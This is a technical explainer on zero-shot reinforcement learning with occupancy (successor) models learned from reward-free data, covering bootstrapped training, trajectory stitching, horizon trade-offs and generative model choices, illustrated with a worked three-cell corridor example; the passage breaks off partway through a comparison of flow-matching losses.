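# Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning with Occupancy Models Learned from Reward-Free Data

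## Reward-free data, future-state occupancy and zero-shot transfer

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by collecting a numerical reward. The reward defines the task, so changing it usually means training again from the start. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to avoid this retraining. The agent first learns about its environment from data that contain no rewards, then must respond immediately when someone specifies a task. Many of the methods rely on predicting occupancy, which describes the states the agent will visit if it keeps behaving in a given way, with earlier visits counting more than later ones.

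### The decision problem and the data

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. A reward function r assigns each state a number, which the agent receives on entering that state. Rewards can also depend on the action or on the state the agent leaves, but the simpler form keeps the formulas short and loses nothing essential.

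Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward collected k steps ahead the weight γ^(k−1). These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter: 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The Q-value of an action is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. With S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on for the states that follow,

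Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(S₁) + γ r(S₂) + γ² r(S₃) + … ].

Reward-free data are recorded transitions (s, a, s′), each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. Such data are useful because agents often cannot experiment freely. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives the examples of health care, industrial control and driving, where trial and error could harm patients, equipment or road users, while records of adequate but imperfect control are plentiful. These logs show how the environment responds to actions, which does not depend on the task chosen later.

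A corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into a wall. Moving right leads from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 3, and moving left leads from 3 to 2, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 1. These six transitions describe the whole environment, so a log that contains all of them is a complete reward-free dataset. The example uses γ = 0.9 and the policy "always right".

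### Occupancy and the value of a policy

The occupancy of policy π, starting from action a in state s, is

m^π(x | s, a) = (1−γ) · [ Pr(S₁ = x) + γ Pr(S₂ = x) + γ² Pr(S₃ = x) + … ].

The factor (1−γ) makes the occupancy sum to 1 over all states x, so it is a probability distribution. In *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020) describe it as the distribution of the state in which the agent stops if it has probability 1−γ of stopping after every step.

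Starting from cell 1, the policy "always right" puts the agent in cell 2 after the first step and in cell 3 after every later step. The agent therefore stops in cell 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stops in cell 3, so the occupancy is (0, 0.1, 0.9). Cell 1 has zero occupancy because the count begins with the state after the first move.

The link to value takes one rearrangement. The Q-value adds up rewards step by step, and at each step the expected reward is a sum over states of the probability of being there times the reward there. For bounded rewards the order of the two sums does not matter. Summing over time first, separately for each state, leaves

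Q^π(s, a) = Σ_x r(x) · [ Pr(S₁ = x) + γ Pr(S₂ = x) + … ] = E[r(X)] / (1−γ), with X drawn from m^π(· | s, a).

A policy's value is thus the average reward over its occupancy, multiplied by the effective horizon. In continuous spaces, an integral replaces the sum. *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on sharing learned behaviour between humanoid robots, describes the identity as separating "how the policy moves" from "how much reward the policy gains".

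Suppose the three cells carry the rewards (0, 1, 5). The average reward over the occupancy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, and dividing by 0.1 gives a value of 46. The agent collects 1 on the first step and 5 on every later step, so summing the discounted rewards directly also gives 1 + 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 + 45 = 46. If the rewards change to (0, 4, 0), the same occupancy gives an average of 0.4 and a value of 4. This again matches what the agent collects, since it visits cell 2 only once, on its first step.

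The prediction gives the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each cell, but not the step at which it arrives. Janner and colleagues point out that the agent does not need this timing to make decisions, because the discount weights already account for it. However, the discount is fixed in advance, so an occupancy computed for γ = 0.9 cannot be used directly for a problem with γ = 0.99.

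Papers define occupancy differently, and mixing their formulas can produce wrong values. This report follows Janner and colleagues, who count from the next state and normalise the occupancy to sum to 1. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) also starts from the next state but omits the factor (1−γ), so the corridor's occupancy becomes (0, 1, 9) and the value is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, with no further scaling. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor too but starts from the current state, which gives (1, 0.9, 8.1). The rewards (0, 1, 5) are then worth 41.4 instead of 46. The policy is no worse; the value is lower because the sum now includes the starting cell's reward, which is 0, and discounts every later reward by one more step.

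### From the successor representation to successor measures

The idea entered reinforcement learning with Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan's concern was how to describe states to a learning algorithm so that what it learns about one carries over sensibly to another. The proposal was that two states deserve similar descriptions when similar states follow them, and Dayan showed on a navigation task that temporal-difference learning, the standard technique for learning values, could also learn such descriptions. The result is the successor representation: a table with one row for each starting state and one column for each state the agent may visit. Counted from the current state and without normalisation, the table for "always right" in the corridor is:

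| Start | Time in cell 1 | Time in cell 2 | Time in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row of the table is an occupancy, and each column is the value function for a reward of 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. When the reward is in cell 3, for example, the values are 8.1 from cell 1, 9 from cell 2 and 10 from cell 3. Any other reward is a weighted sum of these unit rewards, so its values are the same weighted sum of the columns. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, write this as V = MR, where M is the table, R is the list of rewards and V is the list of resulting values. They also trace a closely related matrix, the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain, to a 1960 textbook.

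Neuroscientists also took up the successor representation, as a possible explanation of how animals re-evaluate their options flexibly without simulating the future step by step. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* develops this idea in detail. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) review both the engineering and the brain research.

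A table needs a finite list of states, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. The chance that the robot ever returns to exactly the same configuration is normally zero, so every table entry would be zero too. Successor features avoid this problem by predicting a few chosen properties of future states rather than the states themselves. Blier and colleagues kept the states but replaced the table entries with a measure, which assigns an expected discounted time to every region of the state space. They proved that this successor measure exists for any fixed policy, that its total is always 1/(1−γ), and that V = MR still holds for every bounded reward function.

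The measure can be learned as a density relative to ρ, the distribution of states in the dataset. The model is a function m(s, x) that gives the weight of a recorded state x in the future of s, and the value of s is the average of m(s, x) r(x) over recorded states. If the count begins with the current state, the measure has a point mass at s, which no smooth density can represent. Blier and colleagues add this mass separately. Counting from the next state avoids the problem wherever the transitions themselves spread out smoothly. A limit that is harder to remove is that a density relative to the data can put no weight on regions absent from the data, even if the policy would go there.

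### Between world models and value functions

Two better-known objects also predict what follows from an action. A one-step world model predicts the next state. It is the most reusable of the three because it contains no reward and assumes no policy. To predict further ahead, it has to be rolled out, with each prediction used as the input for the next. Janner and colleagues calculated that at γ = 0.99 such a rollout needs 299 steps to cover 95% of the discounted future. At γ = 0.9 the same calculation gives 29. Small errors carry into later predictions and grow.

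An ordinary value function needs no rollout because it already includes long-run outcomes, but it combines them with the rewards used in training. For example, a value function trained on the rewards (0, 1, 5) stores 46 for cell 1 under the policy "always right". We can't recover the separate contributions of cells 2 and 3 from 46, so we can't use it to work out that the same policy is worth 4 under the rewards (0, 4, 0).

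An occupancy model predicts over a long horizon, like a value function, and does not depend on reward, like a world model. Unlike a world model, however, it depends on the policy. If the agent starts moving left, the table above no longer applies, whereas the six one-step transitions remain true. *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction* (Janner, 2021) also warns that long horizons remain difficult. A world model's errors compound during rollouts at test time, while a value function's errors spread from one estimate to the next during training. An occupancy model has the same problem in training because it usually learns by bootstrapping: the occupancy of a state is a blend of the next state and the next state's own occupancy, so the model trains partly on its own predictions. The large advantage of bootstrapping is that single recorded transitions are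 enough, and the policy whose future the model predicts need not be the behaviour policy that produced them.

### What counts as zero-shot

Touati and colleagues wrote the field's working definition of zero-shot RL, which *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still quotes. An agent observes reward-free transitions and uses them to build a compact representation of the environment. When it later receives a reward function, it must produce a good policy at once, using "only elementary computations" and no further planning or training. They propose judging the policy against a conventional agent trained on the same dataset with the new task's rewards filled in. The comparison is fair because both agents face the same gaps in the data. Systems built to meet the definition are now often called behaviour foundation models, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning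 with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as allowing near-optimal policies for any reward with little or no additional computation.

The new reward can be given as a function or through examples. A function might assign 1 to a goal state and 0 elsewhere, and Touati and colleagues call this case truly zero-shot. In the other case, the agent gets only a fairly small set of states with their rewards, such as recorded situations that a person has scored. They call this "few-shot, zero-planning" because the agent has to infer the task from examples but still may not plan or train. An occupancy model that gives a density over recorded states can use the examples directly by weighting each score, provided the examples are a representative sample of the data. A generative occupancy model samples new states that nobody has scored, so it needs either the reward function or an estimate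 fitted to the examples.

Touati and colleagues concede that the definition of zero-shot RL, taken literally, has a trivial solution, which is to list every possible reward to some precision, train a policy for each, and look up the right one. The list would be impossibly long for any interesting environment, so a practical method has to exploit what tasks have in common. For example, learning to get from a to c shares much with learning to get from a to b and from b to c.

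"Elementary computations" is also vague, and Di Ventura and colleagues try to sharpen it. They exclude fine-tuning and planning because both create behaviour that the learned representation did not already contain. For the remaining computation, they propose a strict standard called instant extraction, which requires that the computation needed to obtain a policy not grow with the number of policies the representation encodes. Searching through a stored collection of policies fails that standard, though researchers commonly accept some such methods as zero-shot. Di Ventura and colleagues leave open how much computation a zero-shot method may use and suggest describing each method by how far it is from instant extraction, which seems wiser than a cut-off that would depend on hardware speed.

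### Valuing a policy and finding one

The occupancy identity provides zero-shot evaluation, meaning that it returns a given policy's value for a new reward. The definition by Touati and colleagues requires zero-shot control, meaning a good policy for the new reward. The corridor example shows that a policy can be evaluated exactly and still be poor. For the rewards (0, 1, 5), "always right" happens to be the best policy from cell 1, with a value of 46. For (0, 4, 0), the identity correctly gives the same policy a value of 4, but an agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 collects 4 on every other step, for a value of 4 / (1 − 0.81), or about 21.

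Evaluation is the easier problem because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Under "always right", a unit reward in cell 2 is worth 1 from cell 1 and a unit reward in cell 3 is worth 9, so both together are worth 10. The best achievable values do not add up this way. The best policy for cell 2 alone earns about 5.3 and the best for cell 3 alone earns 9, but no policy earns more than 10 from both rewards, because the agent cannot shuttle in and out of cell 2 while staying in cell 3. This is also why an agent trained to reach any single goal state has not solved the general problem. Blier and colleagues note that each of its values is for a different policy, one per goal, and that these values cannot be combined afterwards to handle a reward spread over many states.

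In principle, one can solve a control problem by computing the occupancy of every policy, averaging the new reward over each, and keeping the policy with the highest average. The corridor has 2³ = 8 policies that pick one fixed action per cell, so the search is easy. Di Ventura and colleagues run a small demonstration in a four-room grid with 104 states and four actions, which allows 4¹⁰⁴ such policies, or about 4 × 10⁶². Practical methods therefore restrict the search or, as forward-backward representations do, train a family of policies in advance and index it by task.

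One method learns only the occupancy of the behaviour policy and, once the reward is known, chooses the action with the highest value in each state. Di Ventura and colleagues cite good experimental results for a method of this type but warn that it is not guaranteed to be optimal, even when the data contain every transition the best policy needs. This is because each value assumes that the agent returns to the behaviour policy after a single action. Suppose that policy is "always right", the rewards are (5, 0, 1) and the agent is in cell 3. Staying there has a value of 10, while stepping left and then returning to "always right" has a value of 9, so the agent stays. Moving left twice and then staying against the wall would have a value of 45, but the method does not evaluate that sequence.

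## Learning occupancy from single transitions by bootstrapping

In the corridor, we can calculate the occupancy of "always right" with simple arithmetic, because six transitions describe everything that can happen there. For a robot, a model has to learn the occupancy from recordings. The most direct way is to run the policy and see where it leads. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this by drawing a random number of steps, with probability 1−γ of stopping at each one, following the policy for that long, and keeping the state the agent reaches. Each run yields one sample from the true occupancy, and a model can learn from these samples as it would from any labelled data. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation.

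### Why real futures are not enough

Monte Carlo samples describe only the policy that produced them. Janner and colleagues point out that each new policy therefore needs its own runs, and old data can't be reused. Zero-shot control needs predictions for many policies, usually from a fixed dataset that none of them produced.

In principle, one can correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to follow, but a trajectory's weight is a product of factors, one for each step. Suppose the behaviour policy in the corridor moves left or right with equal probability. On average, only one run in 1,024 goes right ten times in a row, and that run needs a weight of 1,024 when estimating the "always right" policy. The estimate therefore depends on a few trajectories and varies widely from one dataset to the next.

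Monte Carlo is still a sensible choice when the goal is to model the behaviour policy itself. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) presents it as the simpler option when there is no need to combine parts of different trajectories, but notes that it is exact only for infinitely long trajectories. At γ = 0.99, about 13% of the discounted future lies more than 200 steps ahead, so a 200-step recording misses at least that much.

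### The occupancy Bellman equation

Bootstrapping avoids long recordings by splitting the future into the next step and everything after it. In the sum that defines occupancy, the first term is (1−γ) P(x | s, a), the one-step transition probability times its weight. Every remaining term contains at least one factor γ. Taking that factor out leaves (1−γ) · [ Pr(S₂ = x) + γ Pr(S₃ = x) + … ], which is the same kind of sum started one step later. If the agent has reached s′ and picks action a′ there, this sum is the occupancy m^π(x | s′, a′). Averaging over the possible next states and actions gives

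m^π(x | s, a) = (1−γ) P(x | s, a) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) m^π(x | s′, a′),

or, in short, m^π = (1−γ)P + γP^π m^π, where P^π stands for the averaging. This is the Bellman equation for occupancy. In the corridor, moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, and from cell 2 "always right" spends all its future time in cell 3. The equation therefore gives 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.1, 0.9), as before.

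The right-hand side is a mixture of two distributions, and it is easy to sample from a mixture. This turns the equation into a training procedure:

1. Draw a recorded transition (s, a, s′) from the data.
2. With probability 1−γ, take s′ as the training example.
3. Otherwise, choose the action a′ that π would take in s′, sample a state from the current model at (s′, a′), and take that state as the example.
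4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the example when started from (s, a).

The procedure works with data from any policy because the environment alone determines what follows action a in state s, so the recorded s′ is a sample from P(· | s, a) whichever policy chose the action. The behaviour policy affects only which state-action pairs appear in the data and how often. Janner and colleagues compare the procedure with ordinary temporal-difference learning of values, in which the training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In this procedure, the next state takes the place of the reward, and the target is a distribution over states instead of a number. The details of step 4 depend on the type of generative model. Forward-backward representations use the same equation with a different loss.

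### Why the updates converge

A model that trains on its own output could end up agreeing with itself and still be wrong. The discount prevents this. Suppose an untrained model of the corridor gives every cell a probability of 1/3, wherever the agent starts. Moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so one exact application of the Bellman equation, called a backup, gives

0.1 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.9 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

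The correct answer is (0, 0, 1). The error, measured by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), falls from 0.667 to 0.6. A second backup gives (0.27, 0.27, 0.46) and reduces the error to 0.54, again nine tenths of its previous value.

The general proof applies a backup to any two models and subtracts one result from the other. The term (1−γ)P is the same in both results, so it cancels, leaving γ times an average of the differences between the models at the next state and action. An average cannot exceed the largest difference in it, so the largest difference between the models after the backup is at most γ times what it was before. This makes the backup a γ-contraction. A backup leaves the true occupancy unchanged, so repeated backups bring any starting guess towards it.

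The guarantee applies to the largest error over all states and actions, so the error at a particular state can rise for a while. In cell 1 of the corridor, the first backup raises the error from 0.567, its value under the uniform guess, to 0.6, because the new error is nine tenths of the larger error at cell 2.

Convergence slows as the horizon grows. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 exact backups at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. An exact backup covers every state and action, and the model must reproduce the result perfectly, which a neural network never does. If each fit adds an error of up to ε, the errors can build up to ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the limit at γ = 0.99 guarantees nothing. Farebrother and colleagues prove that their 2025 method contracts by the same factor in the 1-Wasserstein distance,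 which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their proof also assumes a perfect fit at every round.

### A slowly updated copy

The proof also assumes that the model stays fixed while it supplies the targets. In practice, each update to a network changes its predictions everywhere, including those it will learn from next, so errors can compound. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to keep two copies of the network. One learns at every step, and the other, the target copy, supplies the samples in step 3. After each update, the target copy's parameters move a small fraction τ of the way towards those of the learning copy. Janner and colleagues set τ to 0.005, so their target copy reflects roughly the last 200 updates. Farebrother and colleagues set it to 0.001 in their 2025 experiments, so theirs reflects roughly the last 1,000.

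The target copy slows training but does not change the answer that training converges to. Even if a table's learning copy matched its targets perfectly at every step, the table could still need about 460,000 steps to cut its error a hundredfold with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001. Those 2025 experiments trained for three million steps, more than six times as many.

Long-range predictions also become reliable last, because they are built from shorter ones that the model must learn first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) therefore starts training with an effective horizon of one step and lengthens it steadily. Its model is a variant that takes the number of steps ahead as an input, but it bootstraps in the same way. On one task in a giant maze, the simulated ant learned nothing useful without this schedule.

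### Which next action to use

Step 3 chooses a′, the action π would take in s′. Only this choice depends on the policy, so the same logged transitions can be used for many policies. This step is also the weakest point of the procedure, because the log may contain no example of a′ in s′.

Suppose the corridor log lacks the move from cell 2 to cell 3. Then no training example corrects the model's prediction for moving right from cell 2. If that prediction stays at the uniform guess, the model learns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for moving right from cell 1, while the correct answer is (0, 0.1, 0.9). This error doesn't show up in the training loss, because the transition from 1 to 2 is in the data and the model fits its target exactly. A neural network would extrapolate from similar states and actions instead of keeping the uniform guess, and its prediction might be better or worse.

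The alternative is to use the action logged after s′. This is the SARSA form of the update, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state, action in the original method for learning values. The model then only has to predict from state-action pairs that occur in the data, but it learns the occupancy of the behaviour policy only. Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) choose this form for large datasets in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* because they consider it simpler and more stable.

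When a log comes from many people, however, the behaviour policy is a mixture of their habits, and a single model of it predicts a future in which the agent may switch from one person's habits to another's at any moment. Zheng and colleagues infer a hidden variable, which they call an intention, from the next state and action, and give it to the model as an extra input. They assume that two consecutive transitions share the same intention, so each intention has its own Bellman equation. The model can then represent several recorded behaviours without querying actions outside the data, though it still cannot represent a policy that nobody followed.

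A system can also mix the two updates. Chung and colleagues use the recorded action some of the time and the current policy's action otherwise. They tested this on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot navigation and manipulation. Average success was 0.63 with no recorded actions, 0.66 with 30% recorded actions, and 0.59 with only recorded actions. These averages are close, but results varied widely between tasks. In one giant ant maze, training was stable only when all the actions were recorded ones, whereas agents did better on cube and puzzle tasks with fewer recorded actions. The scores come from complete agents that train on rewards, so they measure the accuracy of the occupancy only indirectly, but they suggest that the right choice of update depends on the data and the task.

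One network can learn to make predictions for both specified policies and the behaviour policy. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026), the model normally receives a code for the policy it should predict. For 10% of each training batch, the code is blank and the update uses the recorded next action, which trains the model to predict the behaviour policy.

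### Joining parts of different trajectories

Bootstrapping can predict futures that no single trajectory contains. Suppose the corridor log consists of two trajectories. In the first, the agent moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. In the second, it starts in cell 2, moves right to cell 3 and stays there. Neither trajectory goes from cell 1 to cell 3, so Monte Carlo samples of the future of cell 1 contain only cells 1 and 2.

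A bootstrapped model of the "always right" policy gives the correct answer. From the second trajectory, it learns that moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 and that the agent then stays there. When it trains on the move from cell 1 to cell 2 in the first trajectory, it uses this prediction for what happens after cell 2. Researchers call this way of combining trajectories stitching, and here it gives (0, 0.1, 0.9) for cell 1.

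The SARSA form does not make this connection. In the first trajectory, the recorded action after arriving in cell 2 is always "left", so the model predicts endless movement back and forth between cells 1 and 2, with an occupancy of about (0.47, 0.53, 0). SARSA updates can also stitch trajectories together, which Zheng and colleagues give as a reason to bootstrap, but only if the trajectories share an action as well as a state. With the target policy's action, the trajectories only need to share a state, as long as one of them contains the action the policy would take there.

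Stitching assumes that the future depends only on the current state and action. If the state leaves out something important, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object, two trajectories may appear to meet when they do not. The model then joins them into a future that cannot happen.

### Errors in training and errors in rollouts

One-step world models accumulate errors during rollouts, and occupancy models accumulate them during training. Janner and colleagues conclude that some accumulation is unavoidable, but that one can choose how much of it happens during training and how much during rollouts.

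The reason is that an occupancy model with a moderate horizon can also be rolled out. Sample a state from the model, choose the policy's action there, sample again from that state, and so on. Each sample is a jump of random length. Let γ be the discount the model was trained with and Γ the larger discount that the task requires. Janner and colleagues prove that weighting the state after the n-th jump by

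α_n = (1−Γ)(Γ−γ)^(n−1) / (1−γ)^n

gives exactly the occupancy for Γ, provided the model is exact. An occupancy for γ = 0.9 can therefore serve a problem with γ = 0.99 after all, though it takes several predictions to do so.

Their proof works by induction on the distribution of the total number of steps, but a coin-flip argument gives the same result more quickly. Suppose an agent pauses with probability 1−γ after each step. At every pause it flips a biased coin and stops for good with probability c = (1−Γ)/(1−γ); otherwise it carries on. The chance of stopping for good after any given step is (1−γ) × c = 1−Γ, as required for an occupancy with discount Γ. The agent makes exactly n jumps with probability c(1−c)^(n−1), which equals α_n.

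For γ = 0.9 and Γ = 0.99, c is 0.1, so the first three jumps have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. In the corridor, the first jump from cell 1 lands in cell 2 with probability 0.1, and every later jump lands in cell 3. The total weight on cell 2 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is correct for an agent that spends only its first step there.

After H jumps, the weight still missing is (1−c)^H. For a task with a discount of 0.99, a one-step model (γ = 0) leaves 0.99^H missing, which first falls below 5% at H = 299, the rollout length given earlier. The table compares the number of jumps needed with the training effort at this discount.

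| Discount of the model | Exact backups to cut training error a hundredfold | Chained predictions to cover 95% of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step model) | 1 | 299 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 228 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1 |

The table shows only step counts, and the size of the error at each step depends on the model and the data. By step count, the middle rows look attractive, since a discount of 0.9 removes nine tenths of the chained predictions for a tenth of the backups. Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, notes that one-step models have generally been easier to train than value functions, which is a reason not to shift all the difficulty to training. Farebrother and colleagues (2025) report that earlier occupancy models struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps, while their own best variants remained accurate at an effective horizon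 of 100 in a maze test. The practical limit therefore depends heavily on the type of generative model.

Chung and colleagues compared otherwise similar agents trained with a one-step model and with an occupancy model. On 50 standard tasks, the success rates were close, at 45% for one-step rollouts and 48% for the occupancy model. On 25 tasks with long horizons, they were 5% and 16%. A model whose prediction horizon could be capped reached 22% on the long-horizon tasks, which suggests that the most distant predictions did some harm. However, neither way of distributing the errors helps much if the model cannot capture the environment. In a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, the two approaches succeeded 5% and 4% of the time, while an agent that learned directly from the recorded trajectories succeeded 46% of the time.

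Stopping a rollout early omits part of the future. Janner and colleagues estimate that part with a learned value function, which is tied to one reward. In their control experiments, the model had a discount of 0.8, the task had a discount of 0.99, and the agent used a single jump. Their formula therefore gave the jump 5% of the weight and the value function 95%, so the fast learning they report is weak evidence that long-range prediction works without rewards.

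Shorter horizons can also help during training. In 2026, Farebrother and colleagues extended the reweighting formula to rollouts in which the policy and horizon change between jumps, and derived a new Bellman equation from it. With probability 1−Γ, the training example is still the next state. Otherwise, the model makes a short-horizon jump from that state, and the coin flip described above determines whether to keep the state it reaches or continue with a long-horizon prediction. Each update therefore reaches many steps ahead instead of one. If a model with a discount of 0.9 were already perfect, each backup would multiply the long-horizon error at 0.99 by 0.891, and reducing the error a hundredfold would take 40 backups instead of 459.

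The new update starts long predictions from states the model generated, which can be wrong, so Farebrother and colleagues applied it to only an eighth to a quarter of each batch. At a discount of 0.995, it reduced prediction error by 2% to 28% in all seven environments they tested, most in the biggest maze. Planning success hardly changed, because their planner chained predictions with effective horizons of only 50 to 100 steps, where the ordinary update was already accurate enough.

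## Generative models that sample discounted future states

The choice of generative model matters more here than in ordinary generative modelling, because bootstrapping reuses the model's samples as training examples. At γ = 0.99, only one example in a hundred is a recorded state. The rest are the model's samples, so any blur or missing region in them carries over into the next round's training data.

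All the models below take a state s, an action a and random noise, and return a sampled future state. They differ in the loss they minimise and in how many network passes each sample requires.

### Adversarial networks, normalizing flows and autoencoders

The first generative occupancy models date from 2020. One of them was a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns the state, action and noise into a sample in a single pass. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a state is a training example and not the generator's output. Janner and colleagues trained the two against each other on

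log D(x⁺ | s, a) + log(1 − D(x⁻ | s, a)),

where x⁺ is a bootstrapped training example and x⁻ is a sample from the generator. The discriminator's updates raise this quantity and the generator's updates lower it. With an ideal discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

This design can be trained from samples without computing probabilities. But adversarial training is hard to stabilise because each network's objective shifts whenever the other network changes, and with bootstrapping the target distribution changes too. When the discount factor is close to 1, a slightly older copy of the generator produces nearly all the "real" examples, so the discriminator mostly compares two versions of the same model.

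The other 2020 design was a normalizing flow, which passes noise through a chain of invertible layers. Because the layers are invertible, one can compute the exact probability density that the model gives to any state, and no discriminator is necessary. The loss compares log-densities directly:

[ log m(x | s, a) − log( (1−γ) N(x; s′, σ²) + γ m̄(x | s′, a′) ) ]².

Here m̄ is the model's target copy, and x comes from the bootstrapped mixture. The Bellman equation uses the density of the one-step transition, which a dataset does not contain. Janner and colleagues therefore put a narrow Gaussian, N(x; s′, σ²), around the recorded next state. The loss is exact only in deterministic environments. If several next states are possible, the correct target averages their densities before taking the logarithm, but training on one recorded state at a time averages the logarithms. Invertibility also restricts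 the design of the layers.

Janner and colleagues tested both designs on two small control problems, a pendulum and a two-link arm, and found the normalizing flows more reliable, especially at high discount factors. They expected tasks with many state dimensions or camera images to be harder.

Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, turned to variational autoencoders and introduced the name "geometric horizon model". They also proved a convergence result for the cross-entropy form of the training, which raises the log-probability that the model gives to each bootstrapped example. A variational autoencoder has two parts. During training, an encoder q compresses the example x into a distribution over a short code h, and a decoder p reconstructs x from h, s and a. To generate a sample, one draws h from a standard normal distribution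 and runs only the decoder. The loss is

−log p(x | s, a, h) + β · KL( q(h | s, a, x) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that stray from the normal distribution used for sampling. If β is too small, sampling draws codes unlike those the decoder was trained on. If β is too large, the codes carry little information and the decoder outputs a blurred average of possible futures, which bootstrapping then uses as training data. Farebrother and colleagues tried ten values of β between 0.1 and 1 in a maze and still found training very unstable.

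### Flow matching from the beginning

Flow matching avoids both the opponent and the invertible layers by building a sample gradually. It starts from a point x₀ drawn from a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the state. A network v_t(x | s, a) gives a velocity for every position x and every flow time t between 0 and 1. Flow time measures progress in producing one sample and is unrelated to the environment's time steps. Solving the differential equation dx/dt = v_t(x | s, a) from t = 0 to t = 1 carries x₀ to a point x₁, which is the sampled state. In practice, a solver takes perhaps ten short steps, computing the velocity at each step and moving the point accordingly.

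To train the network, one takes an example x₁, draws noise x₀ and a random time t, and connects the two points with a straight line. At time t, a point moving along this line at constant speed is at x_t = (1−t)x₀ + t x₁, and its velocity is x₁ − x₀. The loss is the squared error

‖ v_t(x_t | s, a) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖².

Many such lines pass through the same point on their way to different examples, and a network that minimises squared error learns their average velocity there. Suppose the corridor's cells are positions 1, 2 and 3 on a number line. From cell 1, the occupancy of "always right" puts probability 0.1 on position 2 and 0.9 on position 3. At t = 0.5, two lines pass through position 1. One runs from noise 0 to position 2 at velocity 2, and the other runs from noise −1 to position 3 at velocity 4. Given how likely each destination and noise value is, the second line has a probability of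 about 0.845. The network therefore learns the velocity 0.155 × 2 + 0.845 × 4 = 3.69.

It may seem odd that following averages leads to the right distribution. The explanation is a conservation law. Let p_t(x) be the density of moving points at position x and time t. Points neither appear nor vanish, so the density changes only through the flux, which is density times average velocity:

∂p_t/∂t = −div(p_t v_t).

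Points that follow the average velocity produce the same flux everywhere as points that follow the individual lines. Two populations that start with the same density therefore have the same density at every later time, including t = 1, where the lines end at the training examples. A sampled point may follow a path that matches none of the lines, but the samples as a whole have the correct distribution.

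Flows generate samples more slowly than adversarial generators, which need only one network pass per sample. A flow needs one or more passes for each step of the solver. With bootstrapping, this also slows training, because generating a training example requires running the solver.

### Three temporal-difference losses for flows

Farebrother and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of combining flow matching with bootstrapping. All three train on the recorded next state s′ with weight 1−γ, using a straight line from noise to s′. They differ in how they use the target copy for the rest of the training. Let ψ̄_t(x₀ | s′, a′) be the position that noise x₀ reaches by time t under the target copy's flow, given the next state s′ and action a′.

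The plainest version is TD-CFM, for temporal-difference conditional flow matching. It runs the target copy to the end to get an example x₁ = ψ̄₁(x₀ | s′, a′), then handles x₁ like any other data. It draws fresh noise x₀′, connects x₀′ to x₁ with a straight line, and minimises

‖ v_t(x_t | s, a) − (x₁ − x₀′) ‖², with x_t = (1−t)x₀′ + t x₁.

This discards the information about which noise produced the example. The coupled form of TD-CFM keeps this information by drawing the line from the original noise x₀ to the point where the flow took it. The loss is the same except that x₀ replaces x₀′. Pairing each noise value with its own result reduces the number of conflicting lines through a point.

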